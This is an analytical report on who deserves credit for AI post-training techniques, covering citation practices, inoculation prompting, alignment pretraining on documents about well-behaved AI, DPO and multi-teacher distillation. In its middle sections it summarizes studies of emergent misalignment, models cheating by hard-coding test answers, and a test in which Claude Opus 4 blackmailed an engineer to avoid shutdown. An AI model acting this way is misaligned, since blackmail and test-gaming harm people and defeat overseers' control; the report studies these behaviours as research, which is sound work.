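Chalkidis found no documentation of how the first Claude was aligned, so he relied on two research papers that Anthropic had published in 2022, before the model came out. This was sensible, and he flagged it. But presumed use can begin this way, because a later writer may cite his survey as a source on how Anthropic trained Claude and leave out the warning.

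### Credits to other groups

Some of the documents do credit other groups, and how much they establish depends on the wording.

OpenAI gave only weak credit when it said that GPT-4's rule-based reward models were "related to" work by two other teams. One of those teams, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, trained the chatbot Sparrow to follow written rules. The remark shows that OpenAI's staff knew of this work by March 2023 and thought it similar enough to mention, but it doesn't show that they took the idea from it.

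DeepMind's principles for Sparrow were also among the sources for the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023, along with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, as the Future of Life Institute notes. This is firmer than "related to", because Anthropic acknowledged drawing on DeepMind's work. But the credit is for ideas about what the rules should contain, so it doesn't show who invented the method of training a model on such rules.

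Anthropic has also influenced OpenAI's goals. In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they used a framework similar to that of Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who define an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis found versions of these three goals in nearly all the documents he read, and suggests treating Askell and colleagues as a highly influential "undeclared authority" across the industry. The researchers' own statement supports this for InstructGPT. The case is weaker for companies that do not mention Askell, since almost any company would want its product to be useful, accurate and safe. Several could have arrived at such a list independently, as Merton's work on multiple discoveries would suggest.

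Credits for data can be more specific. In one of its 2022 papers on RLHF, Anthropic acknowledged that its work had benefited from public alignment data. Chalkidis gives the example of some 180,000 comparisons between summaries, which OpenAI researchers had released with an earlier paper. A team either used a dataset or did not, so crediting one leaves less room for doubt than referring to similar ideas. Still, Anthropic's credit applies to the experiments in that paper, and extending it to the Claude models that customers later used is an assumption.

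The clearest credit to academics in Chalkidis's survey comes from Alibaba, which releases the weights of its Qwen models. In its 2024 report on Qwen, Alibaba cites Rafailov and colleagues, the Stanford team that proposed DPO, and explains where it used their technique. It first trained the model with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. The model then wrote new responses, a reward model picked out the best and worst, and Alibaba applied DPO again to the resulting pairs. The report shows that Alibaba used an outside technique at two stages of Qwen's training, but not how much worse Qwen would have been with PPO or with no preference training at all.

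This report counts staff at rival labs as outside inventors, so DeepMind's researchers have some claim to credit from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But most readers who ask whether labs owe something to outsiders are not thinking of rival labs' staff. In these examples, the closed labs credit one another, while the clearest credit to a university comes from a developer whose models anyone can download. There are too few cases to tell whether closed labs use less academic work or only acknowledge less of it.

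### How far citations and silence can be trusted

A team may cite a paper because they used its technique, because the work influenced them, or out of courtesy. Researchers routinely cite papers that resemble their own, partly because reviewers and colleagues expect it. A statement such as "We trained the model with DPO" is therefore much better evidence of use than a citation of related work, and it is better still if it also names the training stage and the data.

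Silence is harder to interpret. How much an outsider can learn from it depends on how readily the lab discloses the outside techniques it uses, which is the probability *a* from the earlier discussion of unequal secrecy. Let *p* be the probability that the lab uses a certain technique, as judged by an outsider before reading the lab's report. If the report does not mention the technique, and the lab never claims to use techniques that it doesn't, the probability becomes

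$$\frac{p(1-a)}{1-pa}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab uses a particular outside technique, and the lab's documents don't mention it. If the lab discloses 90 percent of the outside techniques it uses, the probability drops to 9 percent. If it discloses 10 percent, the probability drops only to 47 percent, so the omission is almost no evidence. The InstructGPT paper is probably close to the first case, and a system card from a lab that does not disclose its training stages is much closer to the second.

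Reading more of the same lab's cards may not help much in determining whether it uses a technique. If the lab has a policy of never naming its techniques, that policy would explain every omission, so five cards that leave out a technique are little more evidence than one.

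## What labs' published experiments on their own training show

Labs seldom report in system cards what a technique contributes, but they also publish research comparing a model trained with a technique to one trained without it. Such a paper can contain much of what an outsider needs to assign credit: a measurement of the technique's effect, a list of earlier work and sometimes a statement that the lab trains its products this way. Two techniques have an unusually full public record, and Anthropic had a part in both. The October 2025 papers on inoculation prompting mostly help to settle who had the idea. For the other technique, training on documents about well-behaved AI, Anthropic has also stated which of its models were trained with it.

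### How a control condition became a technique

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. They called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained a model on insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user requested it for educational purposes. That model did not become misaligned.

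The control already contains the idea behind inoculation prompting, since the prompt includes a request for the bad behaviour and the model doesn't turn bad in general. But Betley and colleagues used it to study what causes emergent misalignment, not to propose a way to train models.

Two groups proposed inoculation prompting in October 2025, on the same day and under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and kept them when it answered other questions. The researchers then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and removed the sentence for the test. The new model answered in English, though it still often used capitals. When they used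 a similar sentence about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model only as much as needed to reproduce the training answers. If the prompt already makes the model speak Spanish, reproducing Spanish answers requires little change, so the model is less likely to learn to speak Spanish when the prompt doesn't call for it.

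The method also worked on emergent misalignment. One sentence telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant removed most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, although the model still learned to write such code. The same sentence worked for two other datasets, one of which only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo prompt that was worded much like an effective one but did not mention flawed code did not help. Tan and colleagues also found that models trained on Betley's educational version behaved much like inoculated models, which suggests that the educational request was itself a form of inoculation.

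The second group mainly wanted to know whether a model would still learn the useful part of its training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four prompts, it programmed better than it had before training. The researchers suggest that it may still have learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

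### Who the inventors were

The second paper has eleven authors, but only two, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, list Anthropic as their employer. The two lead authors were Anthropic fellows, five others came from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (a training programme for new researchers), and one each came from Constellation and Redwood Research. By this report's definition, nine of the eleven were outsiders. But Wichers and colleagues also published the work on Anthropic's blog as a product of its Fellows Program, so under a stricter definition of outsider, the work would be largely Anthropic's.

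Tan and colleagues have a clearer claim to be outsiders. They did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk with grants from Open Philanthropy and two other funders, and their listed affiliations include University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. But they did thank Marks for feedback.

The work also had fewer separate origins than the number of papers suggests, because the author lists overlap. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had both worked on Betley's paper. A third October paper, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, applied a similar method to reinforcement learning, using one prompt when the model wrote its answers and another when it learned from them. Azarbal and Wichers were co-authors on each other's papers. So there were probably two lines of work in October, and both groups could read Betley's control. They could also read about a related method,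 preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had described in July 2025. It pushes a model towards a bad trait during training by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt.

According to a footnote in *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, the groups found out about each other too late to merge their projects but early enough to publish together and agree on a name, which Tan's group had proposed. The footnote includes thanks to everyone involved for caring more about the work than about personal credit. Anthropic's blog post also credits Tan and colleagues with the name and cites Azarbal and colleagues.

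Credit for a multiple discovery can hardly be handled better than this, but this outcome depended on both groups intending to publish. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the technique private, its researchers could not have agreed on a name with Tan's group, which would have appeared to be the only inventor.

None of these experiments shows what the technique does for Claude. Wichers and colleagues used small open models from other companies, and both groups studied only supervised fine-tuning.

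### Why adopting the technique takes further work

A developer who wanted to use inoculation prompting in a frontier model must know in advance which behaviour to name. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond" that way. In some of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the technique made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and in some its effect faded with longer training. Tan and colleagues found that a simple system prompt about code could bring the broad misalignment back, so inoculation had restricted the behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

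Real training data also mixes good and bad examples, and the groups disagreed about how well the technique works on such mixtures. In the comments on the joint announcement, a member of Tan's group expected prompts to work much less well when they described only some of the data, as had happened in the group's tests with hidden triggers. Wichers replied that his prompts had worked on an even mix of honest and cheating code. In a later test on clean data, he found that the technique made a model trained on Reddit posts worse at following instructions, but did not have this effect on a model trained on code.

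The researchers were also unsure why it works. One of them wrote in the comments that the original theory was that a model that cheats when the prompt permits it is still following instructions, and so doesn't learn to disobey. The commenter later came to think that the prompt works mainly by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't push it towards a cheating persona. This would make the technique less general than they had hoped, since a single instruction to get reward by any means would not be enough. Wichers and colleagues did find that such general instructions worked less well than specific ones.

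A lab that solves these problems has done much more than copy a paper, and some of the solutions might count as inventions. The method also keeps changing. According to the title of a July 2026 LessWrong post, "inoculation adapters" improve on it. As with RLHF, the name alone would not show which version a lab uses.

### Earlier proposals to train on good examples of AI

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about how AI might deceive people. Some researchers suspect that a model told to act as an AI assistant behaves like the AIs described in this text. If so, developers could remove the bad examples or add good ones.

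Several people proposed versions of this before any lab said it used one. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, traces the approach in *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* (2026) to a February 2023 paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who labelled good and bad text throughout pretraining and found this far more effective than later fine-tuning, though only for small models and simple behaviours. Dearnaley began promoting the idea soon afterwards. LessWrong's *Alignment Pretraining* page, a dated list of posts on the subject, includes his proposals from November 2023 and July 2024. It also includes a March 2025 post in which Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that writing about misaligned AI might be making models misaligned. In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues published a second academic paper on building safety into pretraining.

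Dearnaley tried to work out who had influenced whom, and mostly could not. Turner, when asked, did not remember whether he had read Dearnaley's posts. Dearnaley concluded that he, Turner and a third writer, Beren Millidge, might each have taken the idea from Korbak's paper or thought of it themselves. He called it a "moderately obvious idea" and suspected that people had been slow to pursue it mainly because pretraining experiments are expensive. An outsider has little hope of tracing an idea into a closed lab when even people who publish openly and answer each other's questions cannot establish where one came from.

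Two of the eight authors on Korbak's paper, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, had earlier co-written Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, so Korbak's paper did not come entirely from outside the labs either.

### The outside experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch. The team came from Geodesic Research, a small research group in Cambridge, together with two universities and the UK AI Security Institute. (Dearnaley's January 2026 post is sometimes the first thing people find about this study, but he was not one of its authors.) They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. They kept the models as alike as they could, apart from what each one read about AI:

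- the first read ordinary web text
- the second read the same text without most of its discussion of AI
- the third read ordinary text plus about 1 percent of machine-written documents in which AIs behave badly
- the fourth read ordinary text plus about 1 percent of documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. The researchers described risky situations to the models and had them choose between a good and a bad action. The first model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent, and adding good examples reduced it to 9 percent. Adding bad examples raised it only to 51 percent. The researchers had generated the documents from the same situations as these questions, so they also tested the models on 1,503 questions from a textbook for which they had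 made no matching documents. On those questions, the good examples reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad examples made no difference.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training. They lowered average scores on standard capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

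These are large effects, but choosing between two written options is a much easier test than behaving well during a long task. The team could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. It also did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training for reasoning, deliberative alignment or Constitutional AI, which it described as "all now common at frontier labs". The team's good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. It considered inoculation prompting one of the best available defences against that problem.

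Some of the findings changed between drafts. The team announced the study on 20 December 2025 in a LessWrong post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, when they had generated about 560,000 documents. The final paper used nearly 15 million. In the December version, a model that had read bad examples still behaved worse than the ordinary model after post-training, at 60 percent against 46. In the final paper, it behaved better. Good examples helped in both versions, so that result deserves more confidence than the study's findings about bad ones.

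Anthropic's staff may have influenced the study too. Replying to a commenter on the December post, the team called him "Fabien". He was probably Fabien Roger of Anthropic, whom they thanked in the paper. The commenter suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions, and suggested training an ordinary pretrained model on the documents. The final paper includes a very similar experiment. With the documents added only at the end, the post-trained model chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent with the documents included throughout pretraining.

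### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic described its own version in May 2026. The work began with a fictional test in which an AI agent learns that its operators plan to shut it down and that it can blackmail an engineer to prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 percent of the time.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, that Anthropic's safety training had not covered this kind of situation. Nearly all of it consisted of chats with a user, without tools or independent action. In an unfamiliar scenario, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs in stories do. Part of the evidence is a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario was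 not called Claude.

The researchers tried to change these expectations with synthetic document fine-tuning. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and act. Claude also wrote stories, none of them about blackmail, in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Putting the same information into chats taught the model the facts in the constitution less well.

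They also tried the more direct approach of training on scenarios similar to the test. Here they measured the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, keeping only responses that resist temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
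| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting of responses | about 3 million | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. This is the most surprising result, because in the advice data the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives an opinion.

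The last row matters most for assigning credit. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a prompt, revised it and answered it, and a new copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Claude didn't revise the prompts, misconduct rose only to 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. When the new copy didn't rewrite the answers, misconduct rose to 19 percent, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the rewriting. A team that knew only that Anthropic trains Claude on ethical advice could easily leave this step out, see misconduct fall from 22 to 19 percent and conclude that the technique barely works. The rewriting step also resembles Constitutional AI, so some of the credit for the new dataset may belong to that older technique.

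Kutasov and colleagues also partly answered a question Tice and colleagues left open, whether the effect survives the training that frontier labs use. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents, and put them through reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterward. But the test was fairly gentle, because the researchers used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misconduct. It does not show whether the effect would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on programming tasks that reward cheating, and the researchers stated that their methods would not prevent a model from learning to cheat in such a run.

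### The order of events

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that they had applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, which allows a comparison with the public record:

| | Inoculation prompting | Documents about well-behaved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest close relative in print | February 2025 (Betley's control condition) | February 2023 (Korbak's labelled pretraining text) |
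| Main outside study | October 2025 (Tan and colleagues) | December 2025 (Tice and colleagues) |
| First stated production use | Not mentioned in Anthropic's October 2025 post | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| First detailed account of that use | Not mentioned in Anthropic's October 2025 post | May 2026 (Kutasov and colleagues) |

In the second case, Anthropic released a model trained with much the same method about a month before Tice and colleagues, an outside team, announced their study. Someone who knew only the publication dates would probably get this order wrong, because the team published in the winter and Anthropic didn't announce that it was using the method until the spring. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, at a time when there was no public account of how Anthropic had trained it. Their work could have influenced later Claude models,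 or reached Anthropic privately before December, but no published evidence shows either.

Even Dearnaley, who was better informed than most outsiders, did not know in January 2026 that Anthropic had been using a version of the technique for two months. That month he listed signs that the labs were taking an interest in it: Anthropic had hired some of the researchers who wrote Korbak's paper, Turner was writing about the subject at DeepMind, and OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in pretraining safety. When Anthropic described its work in May, he responded with a post called *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* and wrote in the comments that Anthropic had finally picked up an idea that he and others had been pushing for years.

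He was right that he had proposed it publicly first, including the use of fiction about admirable AIs, but that does not show that Anthropic got it from him. Kutasov and colleagues do not cite him, Turner, Korbak or Tice. They compare their document training to Anthropic's earlier work on auditing models, and cite Stewart Slocum and colleagues for the finding that documents teach a model facts better than chats do. Bowman co-wrote both Korbak's paper and *Teaching Claude Why*, so ignorance cannot explain the failure to cite Korbak. But Korbak and colleagues labelled existing text, while Anthropic wrote new documents about its own model, and Kutasov and colleagues may have considered the methods too different to need a citation.

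How to classify this case depends on how broadly one defines the technique. If the technique is showing a model good examples of AI before post-training, outsiders had published it by 2023, and Anthropic's use of it from November 2025 to May 2026 was probably unreported use, though text of Claude's guidelines that a user recovered from the model gave an earlier hint. If it is the specific method of training on machine-written documents about an AI that behaves well, Anthropic had a working version before Tice and colleagues published theirs, which is closer to unpublished earlier invention. Crediting Tice and colleagues with Claude's good behaviour is the mistake of presumed use. Their achievement was to run the controlled experiment from scratch and release the models and data, which Anthropic has not done.

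Inoculation prompting fits the three errors much less well, because its inventors published early and cited each other. But Anthropic's name is on one of the two papers and is much better known, so readers may still come to think of the technique as Anthropic's, as Merton's Matthew effect would predict.

### How much the documents contributed to Claude

The drop in blackmail from 65 to 19 percent comes from an experimental model that had received only a little ordinary chat training after the documents. Anthropic reports that every finished Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The documents can't explain this whole record, because Haiku 4.5 came out before Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also one of two production models that Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, also reached a blackmail rate near zero.

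A perfect score therefore cannot show whether the new techniques work better than the older, cruder one. Better evidence comes from situations unlike the test, where Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. But those two models also differ in size and in much of their other training, so the comparison cannot isolate the documents' effect. Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 4.5 trained without the documents, and may never have trained one, since training a second frontier model for comparison would be very expensive.

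Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4 and smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods behave as models get larger, although the production models did improve. They published many of the prompts they used to write the documents, which is unusually helpful, but they didn't say how many documents went into each production model or how that amount compared with the amounts of advice data and reinforcement learning. They found that the effects of the three kinds of training add to one another, but didn't report how much each contributed to a finished model.

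Anthropic's researchers also wrote that Claude's improvement since Opus 4.5 came partly from "more prosaic improvements" to its data, training tasks and rewards. These may have mattered more than either the documents or the advice, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what they were or who first thought of them.

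## What openly published recipes show

Some other developers publish much more about their post-training than Anthropic does. Meta, Nvidia, the nonprofit Ai2 and several Chinese companies have described their training stages, and often their settings, in reports on models that anyone can download. These reports are the closest available comparison for the closed labs. Outsiders can learn from them which published techniques well-funded developers adopt, how long they keep them and whom they credit. It is less clear how much of this also applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

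DPO is a good technique to begin with, because its invention, adoption and decline all happened in public.

### How DPO works

None of DPO's six inventors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. All six listed Stanford University, and one also listed CZ Biohub, a nonprofit research institute. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) described RLHF as complex and often unstable, and introduced a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

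Their derivation starts from the goal of RLHF itself, which is to earn a high reward *r* without drifting far from a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Earlier researchers had already worked out what the ideal model for this goal looks like:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as in InstructGPT. *Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Calculating it requires adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, so the formula was of little practical use.

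The Stanford team rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

On this reading, an answer's reward depends on how much likelier the trained model is to give it than the reference model was. When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, only the difference between their rewards matters, and the awkward *Z*(*x*) term is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model gives the DPO loss for one pair of answers:

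$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \quad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- As before, *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training.
- ρ measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began. The loss compares this ratio for the preferred answer with the same ratio for the rejected one.
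- β converts the gap between the two ratios into a difference in reward. With a small β, the model has to move further from its starting point to achieve the same loss.
- σ turns that difference into the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer, and the loss shrinks as this probability rises.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, then with β at 0.1, the value in the large brackets rises from 0 to 0.46. The function σ converts this to a probability of 61 percent, and the loss falls to 0.49. A pair has more influence on training when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

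DPO pursues the same goal as RLHF in fewer steps. The goal, the formula for the ideal model and the statistical model of people's choices all came from earlier work, which the team cited. The team contributed the substitution that made them usable together. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding short conversations, DPO did at least as well as PPO, but the largest model had only 6 billion parameters, so the team could not show that the technique would work on frontier models.

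### Adoption and decline

Meta showed that DPO worked in a much larger model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had relied at first on rejection sampling and added PPO in the last stage. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported using DPO and cited Rafailov and colleagues for it. The training had six rounds, each beginning with new human comparisons between answers from the best models so far. Meta then trained a reward model, used it for rejection sampling, fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers and applied DPO, mostly to the newest comparisons.

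The Llama 3 report gives the learning rate and the value of β (0.1) that Meta used for DPO, and describes some changes to the algorithm. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can make both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Meta modified DPO to prevent this and cited two further papers, so the version in Llama 3 has at least three groups of contributors besides Meta.

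According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Another reason, according to a member of the post-training team quoted by Interconnects, was that the simple loop let separate groups work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same process. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest in Stanford's tests. The public record shows that a university invented the technique and a company validated it at scale. It is much less clear how much of Llama 3's quality came from DPO, since most of Meta's report is about preparing data.

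Nvidia also trained its Nemotron 340B model in 2024 with a variant of DPO that weights pairs by their reward, and Ai2 made DPO the middle of Tülu 3's three stages, between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. Ai2 kept this order for OLMo 3 in late 2025, but by then most leading open developers had dropped DPO. Finbarr Timbers, Lambert's former colleague at Ai2, dates the change to R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning. He told Interconnects that developers now tend to include people's preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning, if they use them at all.

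Lambert suspects that DPO is mostly useful for correcting minor flaws left by training a model to imitate answers. Ai2 fine-tuned OLMo 3 largely on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which OLMo 3 would have been unlikely to write itself, and DPO corrected the flaws that resulted. A developer that trains on its own models' answers has fewer of these flaws to correct. Timbers thinks fashion was also part of the reason other developers dropped preference training. He pointed out that Nvidia still included a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and saw large gains, so the others may have dropped it without careful ablations.

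If the decline is partly fashion, neither the adoption of DPO nor its abandonment is clear evidence of how well it works. But the record does weaken the case for assuming in 2026 that closed labs depend on DPO because open developers did in 2024, since most of those developers have given it up.

### Eight recipes compared

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarizes the stages of the main open recipes. Eight of these recipes are listed below by date. In "agentic" tasks, a model uses tools over many steps.

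| Model | Developer and date | Main stages of post-training | DPO | Specialists merged by on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta, July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3 | Ai2, November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | No |
| OLMo 3 | Ai2, late 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR, in separate branches for reasoning and ordinary instructions | Yes | No |
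| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, distillation into one model | None reported | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, January 2026 | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI, February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use, with distillation across stages | None reported | No, the teachers are earlier versions of the model |
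| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | More than ten specialists, each with SFT and reinforcement learning, then distillation into one model | None reported | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, June 2026 | SFT, RLVR, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists | None reported | Yes |

All three recipes published before 2026 use DPO, but none of the five published since do. Three of those five instead use a technique that was first named in January 2026.

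### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap copies of large models. In 2026 several began using it to solve a different problem. When a developer trains one model on mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, gains in one skill often come with losses in another. Xiaomi's researchers call this the "see-saw" effect in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which gave multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) its name. The method works as follows:

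1. The developer fine-tunes a general model on example responses.
2. It trains separate copies into specialists, mostly by reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's specialists covered search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.
3. The student, which is another copy of the general model, receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
4. The specialist for that kind of prompt reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
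5. Training makes each token more or less likely in the student, according to this signal:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *y_t* is one token, and *y* with the subscript "<*t*" is the tokens before it. If the student gives the token a probability of 20 percent and the teacher gives it 80 percent, the signal is +1.39, and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher gives it only 2 percent, the signal is −2.30.

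The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from answers it wrote itself, including its mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all post-training by this distinction. DPO in its usual form is off-policy, since it learns from a fixed collection of answers. MOPD also gives far more feedback than RLVR, because a teacher returns a number for every token, while a program that checks a long proof returns only one verdict. Xiaomi combined the two kinds of feedback by default.

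Xiaomi's student model matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, which falls short of Xiaomi's claim that it could "perfectly master teacher expertise". On a 2025 mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above its teacher's 93.9. On a test of finding information online, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, well below the teacher's 51.7, and on creative writing it got worse. None of the twelve benchmarks measures safety, so the results don't show whether the student learned the skills of the teacher that specialized in safety.

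Developers who use the name do not all use the same procedure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes comparing the student and teacher on every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only on the one the student wrote. DeepSeek's researchers chose this because they found the alternative, which requires less computation, noisy and often unstable. The procedure entirely replaced their previous final stage of mixed reinforcement learning, but their description of the change does not report how the model would have scored with the old stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes running the process twice, with some of the second round's teachers trained from the first round's student. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used MOPD for Super but not for Lightning.

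The method can also fail badly for reasons that can't be guessed from its name. *MOPD* (2026), a follow-up study, replaced the mathematics teacher with a larger and stronger model from a different line. Training became unstable, and with one version of the loss the score on one benchmark fell from about 52 to below 1. Nvidia's team had similar trouble combining teachers that had been trained differently. A rival who did not know this might well start with the strongest teacher available.

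### The ancestry of the method

The idea of having a learner act and an expert correct it is much older than its use in language models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model with twelve teachers, connects MOPD to interactive imitation learning, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied in 2011. In 2023 two groups applied on-policy distillation to language models, one at Google DeepMind led by Rishabh Agarwal and the other from Tsinghua University and Microsoft led by Yuxian Gu. Alibaba then used the method to train its smaller Qwen3 models from a large one, in about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published a practical guide to the method.

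Xiaomi cited Agarwal, Gu and Thinking Machines. Where DeepSeek introduces the method, it cites Gu and Thinking Machines but not Agarwal or Xiaomi, although Xiaomi's report came out three months before DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek may have reached the same combination as Xiaomi on its own. Timbers recalled that DeepSeek had suggested, in a 2025 revision of its V3 paper, training specialists and combining them. For V3.2, in December of that year, DeepSeek merged six specialists by fine-tuning one model on their answers.

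So even among developers who publish, it is uncertain who first had the whole idea. But the dispute is over a few months between dated documents, and readers can check each step. If a closed lab was merging specialists this way in 2024, these documents would not show it.

### Where the techniques came from

The next table shows where each main technique in the open recipes came from. An "open lab" here is a company that releases its models' weights and describes how it trained them. GRPO, which DeepSeek invented, is a variant of PPO that uses less compute because the developer does not have to train an extra network to predict rewards. Instead, GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average.

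| Technique | Earliest published source | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Academic papers, 2011; OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Universities, then labs that are now closed |
| PPO | OpenAI, 2017 | Now a closed lab |
| Training on a model's judgments by written principles | Anthropic, 2022 | Closed lab |
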